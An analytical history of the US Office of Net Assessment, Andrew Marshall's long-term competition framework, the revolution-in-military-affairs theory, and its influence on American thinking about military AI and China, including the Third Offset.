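# The Office of Net Assessment's influence on US thinking about AI competition with China

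## The Office of Net Assessment and how it compared rivals

The Office of Net Assessment (ONA) is a small office inside the US Department of Defense that compares American military power with that of rival states over periods of decades. It was founded in 1973 and directed for its first four decades by Andrew Marshall, an analyst from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked closely with the Air Force. Marshall first studied the Soviet Union, and from the 1990s his staff paid increasing attention to China. The vocabulary he and his colleagues developed, of long competitions, lasting advantages and costs imposed on an opponent, now appears in American writing about artificial intelligence and China. It is harder to establish how much of that writing descends from the office, partly because the office published so little.

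In *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), Andrew Krepinevich, a former staff member, traces the office's origin to an agreement between Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and James Schlesinger, the defence secretary. They wanted independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, covering its current state, its direction, each side's advantages, and the problems and opportunities ahead. Marshall told his staff, "We're here to inform, not to please," and their findings went directly to the Pentagon's leaders so that the departments below could not block or weaken them.

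About a dozen civilians and officers did this work on 10 to 20 million dollars a year, according to a New York Times report that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). Even 20 million dollars was only about one dollar in every 42,000 of the Pentagon's budget, which was then about 850 billion. A dozen people could not have run the thousands of war games that the report credits to the office alone, so they worked with the armed services and think tanks and paid outsiders for studies. In 1982, for instance, RAND examined for the director how the United States might manage its long rivalry with Moscow. John Van Oudenaren covered American leaders' views of the relationship, and Harry Gelman wrote a companion study.

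Much of the office's work was highly classified. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist who had served in the State Department, wrote in 2019 that some products "went to only one or two consumers". A few later became public, including a 1992 assessment of the military-technical revolution, the idea that new technology was about to change warfare sharply. Because so few people read its work, the office's standing depended on the director's access to the defence secretary. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. Marshall retired in January 2015, and James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded him in May. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reported in 2025 that Ashton Carter, the defence secretary when Baker took over, wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the long studies.

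### What a net assessment is

A net assessment compares the strengths, weaknesses, trends and habits of two rivals. Its purpose is to diagnose where one side is heading into trouble and to find openings that side could use. A 2009 Pentagon directive described the director's job in similar terms, as comparing the standing, trends and prospects of American forces with those of other countries to find threats and opportunities early.

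Soviet air defence shows how net assessment differs from weapons counts and intelligence estimates. A count would list interceptors, radars and missiles on the Soviet side and bombers on the American side. An intelligence estimate would cover only the Soviet side but in more depth, including how well the radars worked and what the next model might do. Neither has to explain why Moscow bought so much air defence. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Marshall and a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, studied that question and concluded that the German invasion had left the Soviets disposed to spend heavily on defending their own territory, and that a separate air defence service with unusual standing kept the money coming. American bombers may therefore be useful in peacetime because they keep Soviet money going into defence, which a list of each side's weapons would not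 show.

In principle, a net assessment offers a diagnosis and leaves policy choices, such as how many bombers to buy, to the secretary. But the office sometimes went further and advocated a way to fight. In its later years it championed Air-Sea Battle, a concept for war with China that opened with stealthy bombers and submarines knocking out Chinese long-range radar.

### Marshall's framework of 1972

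Marshall developed most of the ideas behind the office before it existed. In April 1972, while still at RAND, he published *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, a report for the Air Force that stayed classified until 2010.

He started from the premise that the US strategic arms competition would continue regardless of the outcome of the SALT talks, the negotiations then under way to limit nuclear arsenals. He thought nobody could end the competition, but the United States could influence its character somewhat, a little through arms control and more through how it competed. So the country ought to study the competition, decide what it wanted from it, and choose a strategy.

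Marshall thought the idea that each side in the arms race matched the other missile for missile was either demonstrably wrong or very doubtful. The better of the classified studies showed that each side's forces resulted from bargaining among many organisations with conflicting aims, whose resources were more or less fixed in the short run. Reactions to the other side, or to a new technology, were late and diluted. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a history written under a Pentagon contract, traces this view to Marshall's reading on how organisations behave and to the work on business strategy then under way at Harvard Business School.

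A strategist who sees a rival as a collection of organisations with habits can study those habits. If the rival's budget is limited, money it spends in one area is unavailable for others. The United States faced the same constraint, which worried Marshall more than his popular image as a futurist would suggest. The Soviets had passed the United States in the size of their strategic forces and were closing the gap in military research. American planners had grown used to leading in every technology they thought important and to insuring against remote dangers. On a fixed budget, each expensive hedge against an unlikely threat took money from preparations for likely ones. Marshall feared that rising costs might make the competition unaffordable for the United States.

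He therefore wanted planners to ask where the United States had an advantage, which fields it could let the Soviets lead in, and what the Soviets found difficult. They could then try to move the competition towards areas where the United States was strong and the Soviets had difficulty. Part of this was cost imposition, which meant choosing programmes that would force the rival to spend heavily, or spend badly, in response. Marshall thought the United States could probably do this to some extent and in certain areas. He thought it mattered because the Soviets might otherwise have spent the money on something more threatening, a reason people often leave out when they repeat the idea.

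He also saw that the Soviets could put the same pressure on the United States. They might acquire missiles able to destroy hardened targets, such as silos reinforced against nuclear attack, while the United States held back from building its own in the hope that the Soviets would show similar restraint. The United States would then have to protect its silos at great expense or scrap them and lose the money spent on them, while the Soviets would face no such expense.

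The tools Marshall needed for this hardly existed. He proposed games in which players built up both sides' forces over several years, statistical methods for weighing risks, and better intelligence on how Soviet organisations made decisions. He also wanted to track continuously how the United States was doing relative to the Soviets, which was close to the role of the office he took over soon afterwards.

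The framework's weak point is its first premise. Marshall listed testing that premise as work to be done, but his near-term tasks also included making the case that the competition was unavoidable, to a wider public than the readers of a classified report. An analyst can do both honestly, but making the case gives him a stake in the result of the test.

### Working out who pays

In this example, the countries and figures are invented. Blue spends 1 billion dollars on a new bomber, and Red spends 3 billion dollars on radars and missiles to defend its cities. The exchange ratio is three to one in Blue's favour, and a briefing might include only that ratio. In the table, the bomber stays the same and one circumstance changes at a time.

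| Circumstance | Blue's bill | Red's extra bill |
|---|---|---|
| Red answers once and the matter rests | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Red had already planned to buy $2.5 billion of those defences | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Blue must pay $1 billion a year for five years; Red pays once | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| Red's new defences force Blue into a $4 billion upgrade | $5 billion | $3 billion |
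| Red decides to live with the risk | $1 billion | nothing |

Even where the first line holds, the ratio leaves out the size of the two defence budgets. If Blue's is 20 billion dollars and Red's is 100 billion, Blue has given up 5 per cent of its budget to make Red give up 3 per cent. The ratio also leaves out what the money would otherwise have bought, which was Marshall's point. Blue has done very well if Red takes the 3 billion from a missile programme that Blue would have needed 6 billion to defend against. But if Red takes it from river gunboats that could never reach Blue, Blue has spent a billion dollars to divert money that posed no threat to it. Red also now has 3 billion dollars' worth of air defence, which it will use against Blue's aircraft if there is a war.

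Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, cited the ability of American bombers to get through Soviet air space, and American anti-submarine programmes, as past successes of this kind of strategy. But Marshall recalled that when officials had tried to shape Soviet spending in earlier cases, they had done little staff work or detailed analysis, and the payoff had seemed almost self-evident to them. In words that Andre quotes, there had perhaps been "some rough estimates of cost exchange (without attention to time phasing)", which leaves the third line of the table blank. The second line is also hard to fill in for the bombers. If the memory of 1941 and a powerful air defence service already inclined the Soviets to overspend on air defence, that inclination made them easier to influence, but they would also have spent some of the money even without the bombers, so it is hard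 to know how much the bombers achieved.

In 1986 Weinberger tried to establish the method more firmly by launching a Competitive Strategies Initiative across the Pentagon. He did so largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had been Marshall's colleague at RAND. Planners were to think at least three steps ahead (an American move, the Soviet response and the American counter), starting five years out and looking fifteen to twenty years or more beyond. On paper, this covers the fourth line of the table. The services were lukewarm. When asked which of its programmes supported competitive strategies, one service replied that its entire current programme was a competitive strategy. Weinberger's council of senior officials met six times between May 1987 and September 1988, and by January 1989 the initiative had almost stopped.

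### Closure, restoration and the argument over the office's worth

On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo "disestablishing" ONA. He ordered its civilian staff reassigned, sent its officers back to their services and told the acquisition chief to end its contracts. But he also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with his own priorities. Baker's directorship ended that day. In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office, with lower standing and a smaller budget.

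Public sources give only a partial picture of the office's position in 2026. The Pentagon Historical Office's register of senior posts, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), lists no director of net assessment among the officials in place on 5 August 2026 and includes "Net Assessment" among former and disestablished positions. The register is, by its own account, not comprehensive, and the listing is equally consistent with a vacancy or an office that survives at a lower rank. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis* puts the fiscal 2026 budget request for one of the office's research lines at 3.5 million dollars. The stated purpose of that line is the office's traditional one of providing independent, long-term assessments to the secretary and deputy secretary. The figure predates the office's restoration and covers only that line, so it does not indicate the present total.

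The office's most persistent opponent in Congress was Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa. Five weeks before the closure, he wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the Pentagon still needed ONA, and requested information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on ten years of its contracts. After the closure, he called the office "wasteful and ineffective". His question about output was fair, because an office named for net assessments should be able to show them, and secrecy meant that ONA had to show them to few people. The sums involved were small by Pentagon standards, but that addresses only his complaint about waste, not the one about results.

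Other critics, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, said the office had too often ignored the ongoing wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of distant ones that might never happen. Its defenders would say that studying distant wars was its job. ONA took on high-risk research that the rest of the Pentagon was unlikely to do, and some of it led to nothing tangible.

Another worry is that such an office inflates threats. The worry has some basis, because people assigned to find dangers twenty years away will find some, and no one can check their predictions until then. Marshall's method partly countered this by requiring analysts to look as hard for a rival's troubles as for its strengths. A Soviet Union that wasted money on air defence, for example, was a less frightening opponent than one that spent efficiently. Only people who have read the classified assessments can judge whether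 they kept that balance.

Krepinevich bases much of his defence of ONA on its work on China. In the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to settle into the American-led order, ONA's analysts concluded that China meant to build the means to overturn it, and he calls their findings prescient. They did foresee the military rivalry early, but one correct forecast does not establish a good record, and because most of ONA's work is secret, outsiders cannot count its misses. Krepinevich had also served in the office. Thomas Mahnken, who objected that the Pentagon was giving up a guide to long rivalries just as it entered another one, leads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank that worked closely with ONA. These ties do not make either man wrong, but they mean that much of the praise for ONA comes from people connected to it.

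In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), published by RSIS in Singapore, Yang Zi argued that closing the office would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities, weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy and raise the risk of miscalculation. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if no one else in the American government was doing such analysis well.

### What would count as influence

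Showing that ONA shaped later American thinking about AI and China takes evidence, and the available evidence comes in three grades.

The best evidence of the office's influence is a later document that cites its work. Andre's history cites Marshall's 1972 report as the origin of the ideas behind Weinberger's initiative, and several later reports on AI drew on a 2016 ONA study of the subject. A citation proves that later authors knew the work, but it doesn't necessarily prove that the work changed their minds, since authors also cite work they already agree with. A citing author may also have ties to the office. Andre, for example, thanks Marshall among the people who helped with the history.

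The next kind of evidence is a personal connection, where someone served on ONA's staff, took a contract from it or worked beside Marshall, and later wrote or decided something that reflects his thinking. Allison is the clearest example. He knew Marshall at RAND, shared his interest in organisations and long-term planning, and then gave Weinberger the advice that produced the initiative. Without that advice, the link would be only a shared former employer, and thousands of people have worked for RAND or for the think tanks that ONA paid. A connection shows that an idea could have passed from one person to another, but it takes other evidence to show that it did.

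The weakest evidence of influence is resemblance, where the same idea appears with no citation or known link. Marshall himself said that competitive strategies were not a new idea, and he had taken a good deal from the business schools, where anyone else could find it too. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) already described two rival schools of thought on the subject, one that borrowed from business planning and another that built on economics. An American official who writes that the country must compete over decades and play to its strengths may therefore be drawing on Marshall or on a management course. According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who led the Pentagon's search for a new technological edge from 2014, held that new technologies such as AI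 had to come with new organisations and new ways of fighting. ONA had been teaching much the same lesson for years, but the similarity alone doesn't show whether Work learned it there, from someone Marshall had trained, or from the military history that both men read.

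## Revolutions in military affairs, and whether AI is one

The lesson Robert Work and ONA shared is the core of a theory about revolutions in military affairs. A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a sharp change in how armed forces fight. It happens when they combine a new technology with a new operational concept, meaning a worked-out way of fighting with it, and a new organisation. Krepinevich gave the theory its best-known American form in July 1992, when he was an army officer on Marshall's staff. CSBA published his assessment ten years later as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). The title uses an older term, borrowed from Soviet writers, that "RMA" replaced because readers kept taking it to mean technology alone.

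The size of the change matters more than its speed. Krepinevich estimated that armies took about a generation to get from the trenches to mechanised warfare, and that nuclear weapons and doctrine took 10 to 15 years. He thought the revolution of the 1990s might make forces ten or more times as capable as similar forces of the previous two decades.

A hypothetical example shows why he insisted on all the parts. Suppose an artillery brigade needs 60 minutes to find a target and another 40 to get permission to fire from three headquarters. Software that finds the target in one minute cuts the total from 100 minutes to 41, making the brigade about two and a half times as fast. Cutting approval to 4 minutes without changing the search brings the total to 64, which is about one and a half times as fast. Both changes together bring it to 5 minutes, which is twenty times as fast. A brigade that buys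 only the software improves on what it already had, but its commanders may conclude that the technology was oversold.

### German armour as a test case

In May 1940 the French and German armies both had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany defeated France in six weeks. The Germans concentrated tanks in panzer divisions, coordinated them with aircraft by radio, and broke through so that slower infantry and artillery could follow. The French had planned to use the same machines to improve on the way they fought in the First World War.

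Britain is a harder test because it led in mechanised warfare in 1918 yet built nothing like the panzer divisions. Its writers had described fast armoured operations, and its army had set up a tank corps to experiment with them. Krepinevich blamed organisational resistance to change but acknowledged other causes. British leaders hoped to avoid sending a large army to the Continent, while German officers could not avoid a continental war and feared another long one under blockade. The Treaty of Versailles had also taken away Germany's tanks and aircraft, so its officers had no old ones to protect.

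The case supports the definition, because the technology was similar on all sides while the concept and the organisation differed. But it also suggests that a country's strategic position strongly influences whether its army reorganises, which is not one of the definition's three parts. The proof also came late, since an observer in 1935 would have found tanks, theorists and experiments in several countries but could not have been sure which would matter. Krepinevich had the same difficulty in 1992, when he conceded that no battle had yet proved the new revolution the way the fall of France had proved the old one.

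### From Soviet theory to the 1992 assessment

Soviet officers worked out the modern version of the idea by watching American weapons programmes. They had been discussing a third revolution of the twentieth century since the mid-1970s, according to CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011). So Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, probably did not invent the term in 1982, as Air & Space Forces Magazine says he did, though he gave it the authority of his office. The Soviets were worried about what they called a reconnaissance-strike complex, in which sensors find a target, computers pass on its position and a long-range guided weapon hits it soon afterwards. Ogarkov argued in 1984 that conventional weapons linked in this way would come close to nuclear weapons in effect. Soviet writers expected a second stage to follow, with lasers, particle beams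 and robotics.

Marshall's staff noticed these writings in the 1970s. He later recalled that the Americans were building the revolution while the Soviets were theorising about it. Because the theorists seemed alarmed, his office concluded that the United States should invest further in the same systems to alarm them more. This was cost imposition, the approach he had set out in 1972. ONA therefore first used the idea to put pressure on Moscow and only later examined whether it was true. Soviet alarm was better evidence of what Moscow feared than of how wars would change.

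The examination began in 1991. On 24 January, a week into the air campaign against Iraq, Marshall and Krepinevich discussed how they would recognise a new blitzkrieg if they saw one. The resulting assessment was unusual for the office. It relied very little on secret information, and Marshall convened many panels of experts, hoping to give them a shared vocabulary. He also wanted the Pentagon's leaders to act on it. The covering memo to Krepinevich's original 1992 text urged its recipient to read at least the four pages on how to manage innovation.

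Krepinevich judged that the United States was roughly where armies had been in the early 1920s, with another ten to twenty years or more to go. He expected war to become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", because a force that could track a target would probably be able to destroy it. Forces would strike across a whole country at once instead of fighting their way in from the front. Small, stealthy, networked and increasingly automated weapons would gain importance, while tanks, piloted aircraft, large warships and large satellites would lose their central place. The key breakthrough would come when a military linked its networks for finding targets to those for firing at them.

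He also expected civilian companies to lead in many of the important technologies, and regional powers to settle for denying an area to the United States instead of controlling it. The AI industry fits the first forecast well, and China's military build-up fits the second. His ranking of competitors was less accurate. He thought Japan and Germany (or the European Union) could already compete fully, and put China with France and Russia among those that might within twenty years. He expected hierarchical societies to adapt badly, which is hard to reconcile with China's progress. Tanks and aircraft carriers are still central to American forces. A defender can blame the armed services for that instead of the forecast, but the theory is difficult to test if its misses can be explained away like this.

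### The 20XX games and the 20YY report

Krepinevich later directed CSBA, which became the main promoter of these ideas outside the Pentagon. *Strategy for Staying Ahead* (1999), a collection of CSBA's essays for the department, warned that long periods of military dominance are rare and that America's would probably end too. CSBA also helped run ONA's most elaborate attempt to imagine the next war.

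That project grew out of a 1993 paper for ONA by Michael Vickers on war in 2020. The "Future Warfare 20XX" wargames it inspired ran from November 1995 to December 2000. Vickers and Martinage (2001) counted nine major games and six workshops in the final report, *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series*. The defence contractor SAIC ran the early ones, and CSBA joined in late 1996. Teams of eight to twelve, mostly mid-ranking officers, played three or four moves, about one a day. ONA also paid for a review in which Blackwell (2000) drew on the decade's RMA games to suggest experiments with new military capabilities.

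The designers modelled the opponent, a "large peer competitor", on a rising China. It was an expansionist autocracy with a strong economy and had already absorbed Taiwan. In the three scenarios, it invaded an independent Siberian republic for oil and gas, moved into Kazakhstan, or intervened in an Indonesian civil war. The designers chose these scenarios for the military problems they posed and did not claim they were likely.

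The biggest of those problems was anti-access/area denial, meaning weapons and sensors that keep an opponent's forces out of a region. The competitor could find and sink most ordinary surface ships within a few thousand kilometres of its coast, and could hit airbases with waves of missiles. The American side therefore relied on submarines carrying several hundred missiles each and on stealthy long-range aircraft, many of them uncrewed. The games included attacks on satellites, and specialist forces fought for control of computer networks. Some drones were highly autonomous, and in the tank battalions of the heaviest American ground units only one vehicle in four had a crew.

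"20XX" stood for roughly 2025 to 2030, a period that has now begun. China has the long-range missiles, drones and anti-satellite weapons that the designers imagined, but it has not absorbed Taiwan. No army has the regiments of infantry in powered suits that the designers gave the American side.

The designers built three assumptions into every game: nuclear weapons would keep conventional wars limited, attackers would have the advantage over defenders, and stealth would be central to survival. They held these fixed so they could compare games, and warned that the assumptions might be wrong. Twelve years later, Work and Brimley (2014), in *20YY*, cited the same report but described the three assumptions as conclusions that players and observers had reached by the end of the series. This is a serious mistake, because a game can show what follows from an assumption but cannot confirm it, and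 a reader of *20YY* would think that five years of play had confirmed all three.

Work was then chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Shawn Brimley directed studies, and he moved to the Pentagon within months. Their endnotes leave little doubt that Work knew ONA's version of the theory. They adopted Krepinevich's 1992 definition almost word for word, cited it, and retold the history of Vickers's paper and the games. Like the game designers, they left the date of their imagined future vague to avoid needless argument about it. Work also had a personal connection through the analyst Barry Watts, with whom he had spent a year discussing guided weapons when both were at CSBA in 2006.

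Work and Brimley expected the new revolution to rest on unmanned and increasingly autonomous machines. Guided weapons were spreading to America's rivals, and people and crewed vehicles had become so expensive that American forces would probably shrink. Meanwhile, advances in computing, AI and robotics would make unmanned systems cheaper and more capable, and numbers would matter again as militaries fielded large fleets of inexpensive machines. Work and Brimley avoided the term "RMA" because its enthusiasts in the 1990s had promised that sensors would lift the fog of war and that precise weapons would make wars short and clean, and they rejected both promises. CNAS, which published their report and so had some interest in promoting it, later called it the intellectual foundation of the Third Offset, the programme Work led at the Pentagon.

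### The argument that AI is the next revolution

Krepinevich gives the theory's most recent full statement in *The Origins of Victory* (2023), where he argues that a new military revolution is emerging from AI, synthetic biology, quantum computing and other technologies. Applied to AI, his argument has three premises: rivals now have precision strike, so the old American advantage is disappearing; AI and autonomy will change how forces find targets, make decisions and strike; and the first military to reorganise around them will gain a large lead. If all three hold, the United States is in a race it could lose badly.

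The spread of precision strike is the best supported of these. Work and Brimley pointed out in 2014 that Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach American bases across East Asia, and that Iran was passing guided weapons to Hezbollah. Hudson Institute's *The Origins of Victory* (2023), the notice for a discussion with Krepinevich, said China was rapidly closing the gap, if it had not already closed it. Much smaller powers can now strike precisely too. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Pivot to Putin*, a 2025 interview with the journalist Shashank Joshi and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, put Ukraine's hit rate with cheap precision weapons above 80 per cent.

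Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, questions how much precision weapons achieved. Coalition forces lost very few people in the Gulf War, and many observers credited the technology. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Biddle argued that the technology produced such a one-sided result only because American crews were highly skilled and the Iraqis made elementary mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. American losses rose sharply when he corrected such mistakes in computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting. Work and Brimley's own figures partly support him, since guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions American forces used in the war.

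In the London Review of Books, Andrew Cockburn complained that the military and its suppliers had accepted the technological explanation without challenge, and he called the 1992 assessment "celebratory". This is only half fair, because Krepinevich had written that the Iraqis could have blunted the American advantage with simple measures, and that American forces struggled to find mobile missiles or to judge what their bombs had hit. Rivals do have these weapons, but Biddle's objection means that counting them overstates the threat if the rival's crews and commanders are poor, and China's have not fought a major war for decades.

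The second premise is that AI will change how forces find, decide and strike, and it could plausibly do so in several ways. Sensors already collect more data than people can sift, so software that picks out a tank in an image saves analysts' time. A drone that can steer itself to a target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Machines that coordinate with one another can attack in swarms too large for human pilots to direct. The technical forecasts have held up too. In 2000 Michael O'Hanlon predicted revolutionary progress only in computer hardware and software. In a 2018 retrospective for Brookings, he judged that he had been right about computers but should have added robotics.

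The sharpest doubt about this premise comes from close to Marshall's own circle, in Owen Daniels's *The "AI RMA"*, which won a prize named after Marshall. Daniels applied the elements of the 1992 assessment to American and Chinese military AI, and found that in the near term AI was more likely to complete the reconnaissance-strike revolution than to start a new one. This is persuasive by Krepinevich's original standard, because he had said that the work of joining the networks that find targets to those that fire on them was unfinished, and AI helps most with that work. AI has advanced enormously since Daniels wrote, which weakens his near-term forecast, but his test also covered concepts and organisation, which change more slowly than software. Horowitz, too, said in CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that he doesn't love the word "revolutionary", and recalled similar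 talk after the Gulf War.

If AI completes the revolution that began with sensors and guided weapons, decades of American experience with them remain an asset, and the sensible course is to add AI to them. If AI starts a new revolution, much of that equipment may soon be obsolete, as battleships were about to be in 1935.

The third premise, that the first to reorganise gains a large lead, is the weakest. Germany in 1940 fits it, but Krepinevich's history also includes the American and Japanese navies, which both mastered carrier warfare between the wars, so neither had the dominance Germany enjoyed on land. Germany kept that dominance only until about 1942. Krepinevich also noted that a follower can sometimes overcome a barrier with far fewer resources than the leader needed. A Lawfare review of *The Origins of Victory* noted the same pattern in precision warfare, where China and Russia caught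 up quickly.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe challenge the premise more deeply in *Engines of Power* (2021), which compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that spread into almost every industry. Electricity changed armed forces in many small ways over decades, and some of its largest effects were indirect, through more productive factories. Ding and Dafoe expect AI's military effects to be profound but also broad and delayed, and to favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. On this view, having engineers and firms across the economy who can use AI well helps a country more than being first to form an AI brigade. AI may spread faster than the analogy suggests, since a new model can reach users within hours of its release, while electrification needed wires and new factories. But retraining officers and rewriting procedures will still take years.

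The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. Both sides had the technology, the concepts and the organisation, but neither achieved a breakthrough like Germany's. Drones have changed how both armies fight, so something like an RMA may well have happened, but it resembles carrier warfare more than the fall of France. American officers have drawn a lesson similar to Krepinevich's. The opening essay in the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), published at West Point, argues that AI and drones are already reshaping combat and that technology without doctrine creates vulnerability.

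In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2019), Christian Brose pointed out that US officials had called for this change since 1992, under names that included network-centric warfare, transformation and the Third Offset, and had failed to deliver it. ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a 2025 interview with a former navy secretary, covered one likely reason, which is that the Pentagon is rigid and divided and gives too little weight to AI. Brose saw the delay as grounds for urgency, but a sceptic could answer that the United States went a quarter of a century without the promised reorganisation and suffered no defeat like France's in 1940. Both readings fit the facts so far, because the United States lost its near monopoly on precision strike in those years but did not fight another great power.

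### Marshall's Chinese readers

Writers often claim that the Chinese military translated Marshall's work. The claim dates from 2012, when General Chen Zhou of China's Academy of Military Science told *The Economist* that Chinese officers had studied the RMA exhaustively, that Marshall was their hero and that they had translated every word he wrote. Chen, the main author of several Chinese defence white papers, was in a position to know. He cannot have meant "every word" literally, since most of the office's work is secret, but Chinese officers could read the 1992 assessment once CSBA had published it.

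Chinese doctrine now describes war as moving from a mechanised form to an "informationized" one, built on networks and precision weapons, and then to an "intelligentized" one, in which AI does much of the sensing, deciding and control. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as approaching. Chen's remark is reasonable evidence that Marshall helped to shape the idea of informationized war. The only evidence that he influenced the AI stage is its resemblance to his ideas, and Chinese officers had other models, including the Gulf War and the Soviet writers who had forecast a second stage with robotics.

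Soviet officers built their theory by watching American programmes, ONA built its own on Soviet theory, and Chinese officers then studied ONA's. American analysts should therefore be careful about citing Chinese writing on AI and war as independent confirmation that a revolution is coming, because that forecast may have come partly from the Pentagon.

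## The Third Offset and the National Security Commission on AI

Two years after General Chen praised Marshall, Robert Work became the Pentagon's second-ranking official and set out to keep American forces ahead of China's through a programme he called the Third Offset. An offset strategy uses a technological advantage to cancel a rival's advantage in numbers, position or weapons. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the United States and its main allies. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the economy, so he relied on the threat of nuclear weapons. By the mid-1970s the Soviets had caught up in nuclear arms, and American officials, including the engineer William Perry, turned to stealth aircraft, better sensors and guided weapons that could destroy Soviet tanks far behind the front.

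Gentile and colleagues point out that "First Offset" and "Second Offset" are largely later labels. Nobody used the first in Eisenhower's day. The second is closer to the language of its time. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) counted the word "offset" 15 times in one annual report by Harold Brown, the defence secretary whom Perry served. Work argued for a third offset on the grounds that the first two had succeeded, but neither was tested in the war its designers had prepared for, because the Soviet army never attacked Western Europe.

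### From CSBA to the Pentagon

Robert Work served 27 years as a Marine Corps officer, starting in the artillery, and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then joined CSBA, where he rose to vice president, entered the circle around Marshall and Krepinevich, and studied the 20XX wargames. He was under secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013 and ran CNAS for a year before returning to the Pentagon on 1 May 2014.

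Shortly before he took office, Work went to see Perry; Marshall, who still directed ONA; and Paul Kaminski, who had helped lead the development of stealth. They confirmed his fear that the United States would soon lose the technological lead it had held since 1945. Work also studied how Perry's generation had approached its task. Perry knew he could not order the Air Force to put guided weapons ahead of everything else, so he started small and improved the technology until the services accepted it.

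### What the Third Offset set out to do

Work explained his diagnosis in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017). China and Russia would fight close to home, while most American forces would have to cross an ocean. Both countries had nearly caught up in building battle networks, which link the sensors, command posts and weapons that a modern force uses to find and strike targets. They had also spent heavily on ways to break American networks through hacking, jamming and attacks on satellites.

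In June 2014 Work and two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari, drew up five lines of effort:

1. Strategy: treat China and Russia as competitors and possible enemies instead of potential partners.
2. Operational concepts: have each service work out new ways of fighting.
3. Innovation: revive a research programme from the 1970s to find the next generation of technology.
4. Wargaming: use games to test what each technology or concept was worth.
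5. Information: decide which new weapons to reveal, so as to deter an attack, and which to hide for use in a war.

The White House, which was still trying to build a friendlier relationship with China, resisted the first line. Work and others complained that until the end of Barack Obama's presidency, it would not accept language calling China a potential adversary.

Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary, announced the effort on 15 November 2014. Work ran it through the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which he led with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. Fifteen to twenty officials attended its quarterly meetings. A working group of colonels and civilians, called the Breakfast Club, prepared the panel's business. Bajraktari recalled that about a third of the club believed in the project at the start, another third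 were curious sceptics, and the rest came because they were ordered to. Many officers thought the project repeated ideas they had already heard as the "revolution in military affairs", and the services feared that they would lose brigades, squadrons and ships to new technology.

AI was meant to make the whole battle network faster. Software could pick out targets from large numbers of images and help commanders decide which to shoot first. Unmanned craft could extend the reach of American weapons and take losses that would otherwise fall on crews, and autonomous systems could help keep units supplied. Work also thought it critical that the machines share common data standards, so that they could pass data directly to one another while an officer monitored it and stepped in when a decision was needed.

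The material results were modest. Work told Muradian (2018), in *CNAS' Work on China's Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages*, that the Pentagon had moved 20 billion dollars into advanced capabilities in 2016 and 2017. That was less than 1 percent of a 3 trillion dollar defence programme, and he did not think it was enough. One office with the same aims, which predated the Third Offset, adapted the SM-6 anti-aircraft missile so that it could also sink ships, a useful and fairly cheap change but hardly a new way of fighting.

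The larger result was the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy, which ranked competition between states above terrorism, called China a strategic competitor, and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Gentile and colleagues take this as proof of Work's influence. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon strategy official, told them that the department could not have produced the document without the Third Offset. But Gentile and colleagues concede that nobody can show a direct link, and they relied heavily on interviews with participants. Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea were also pushing officials to focus on competition between states, and several of Work's senior colleagues already shared his view of China by 2014. Work probably sped up a change that was coming anyway. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel only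 once, and it last met in mid-2018.

### Where its ideas came from

The name came from Kaminski. Work watched a video, dated 22 January 2014, of Kaminski describing the two Cold War cases in a talk, and afterwards discussed the talk with him.

The origin of Work's ideas about AI is less clear. Gentile and colleagues credit the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, with "indelibly" shaping his thinking through its study of autonomy. This appears in their account of his activities between June and November 2014. But the first briefing listed in Defense Science Board (2016) took place in February 2015, and the board gathered information until that August.

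| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Work and Brimley publish *20YY*, on robotic and autonomous warfare |
| May 2014 | Work becomes deputy secretary |
| November 2014 | Hagel announces the programme |
| February 2015 | The board hears its first listed briefings, including one from a CNAS analyst |
| March 2015 | Work himself briefs the board |
| August 2015 | The board finishes gathering information |
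| June 2016 | The board publishes its report |

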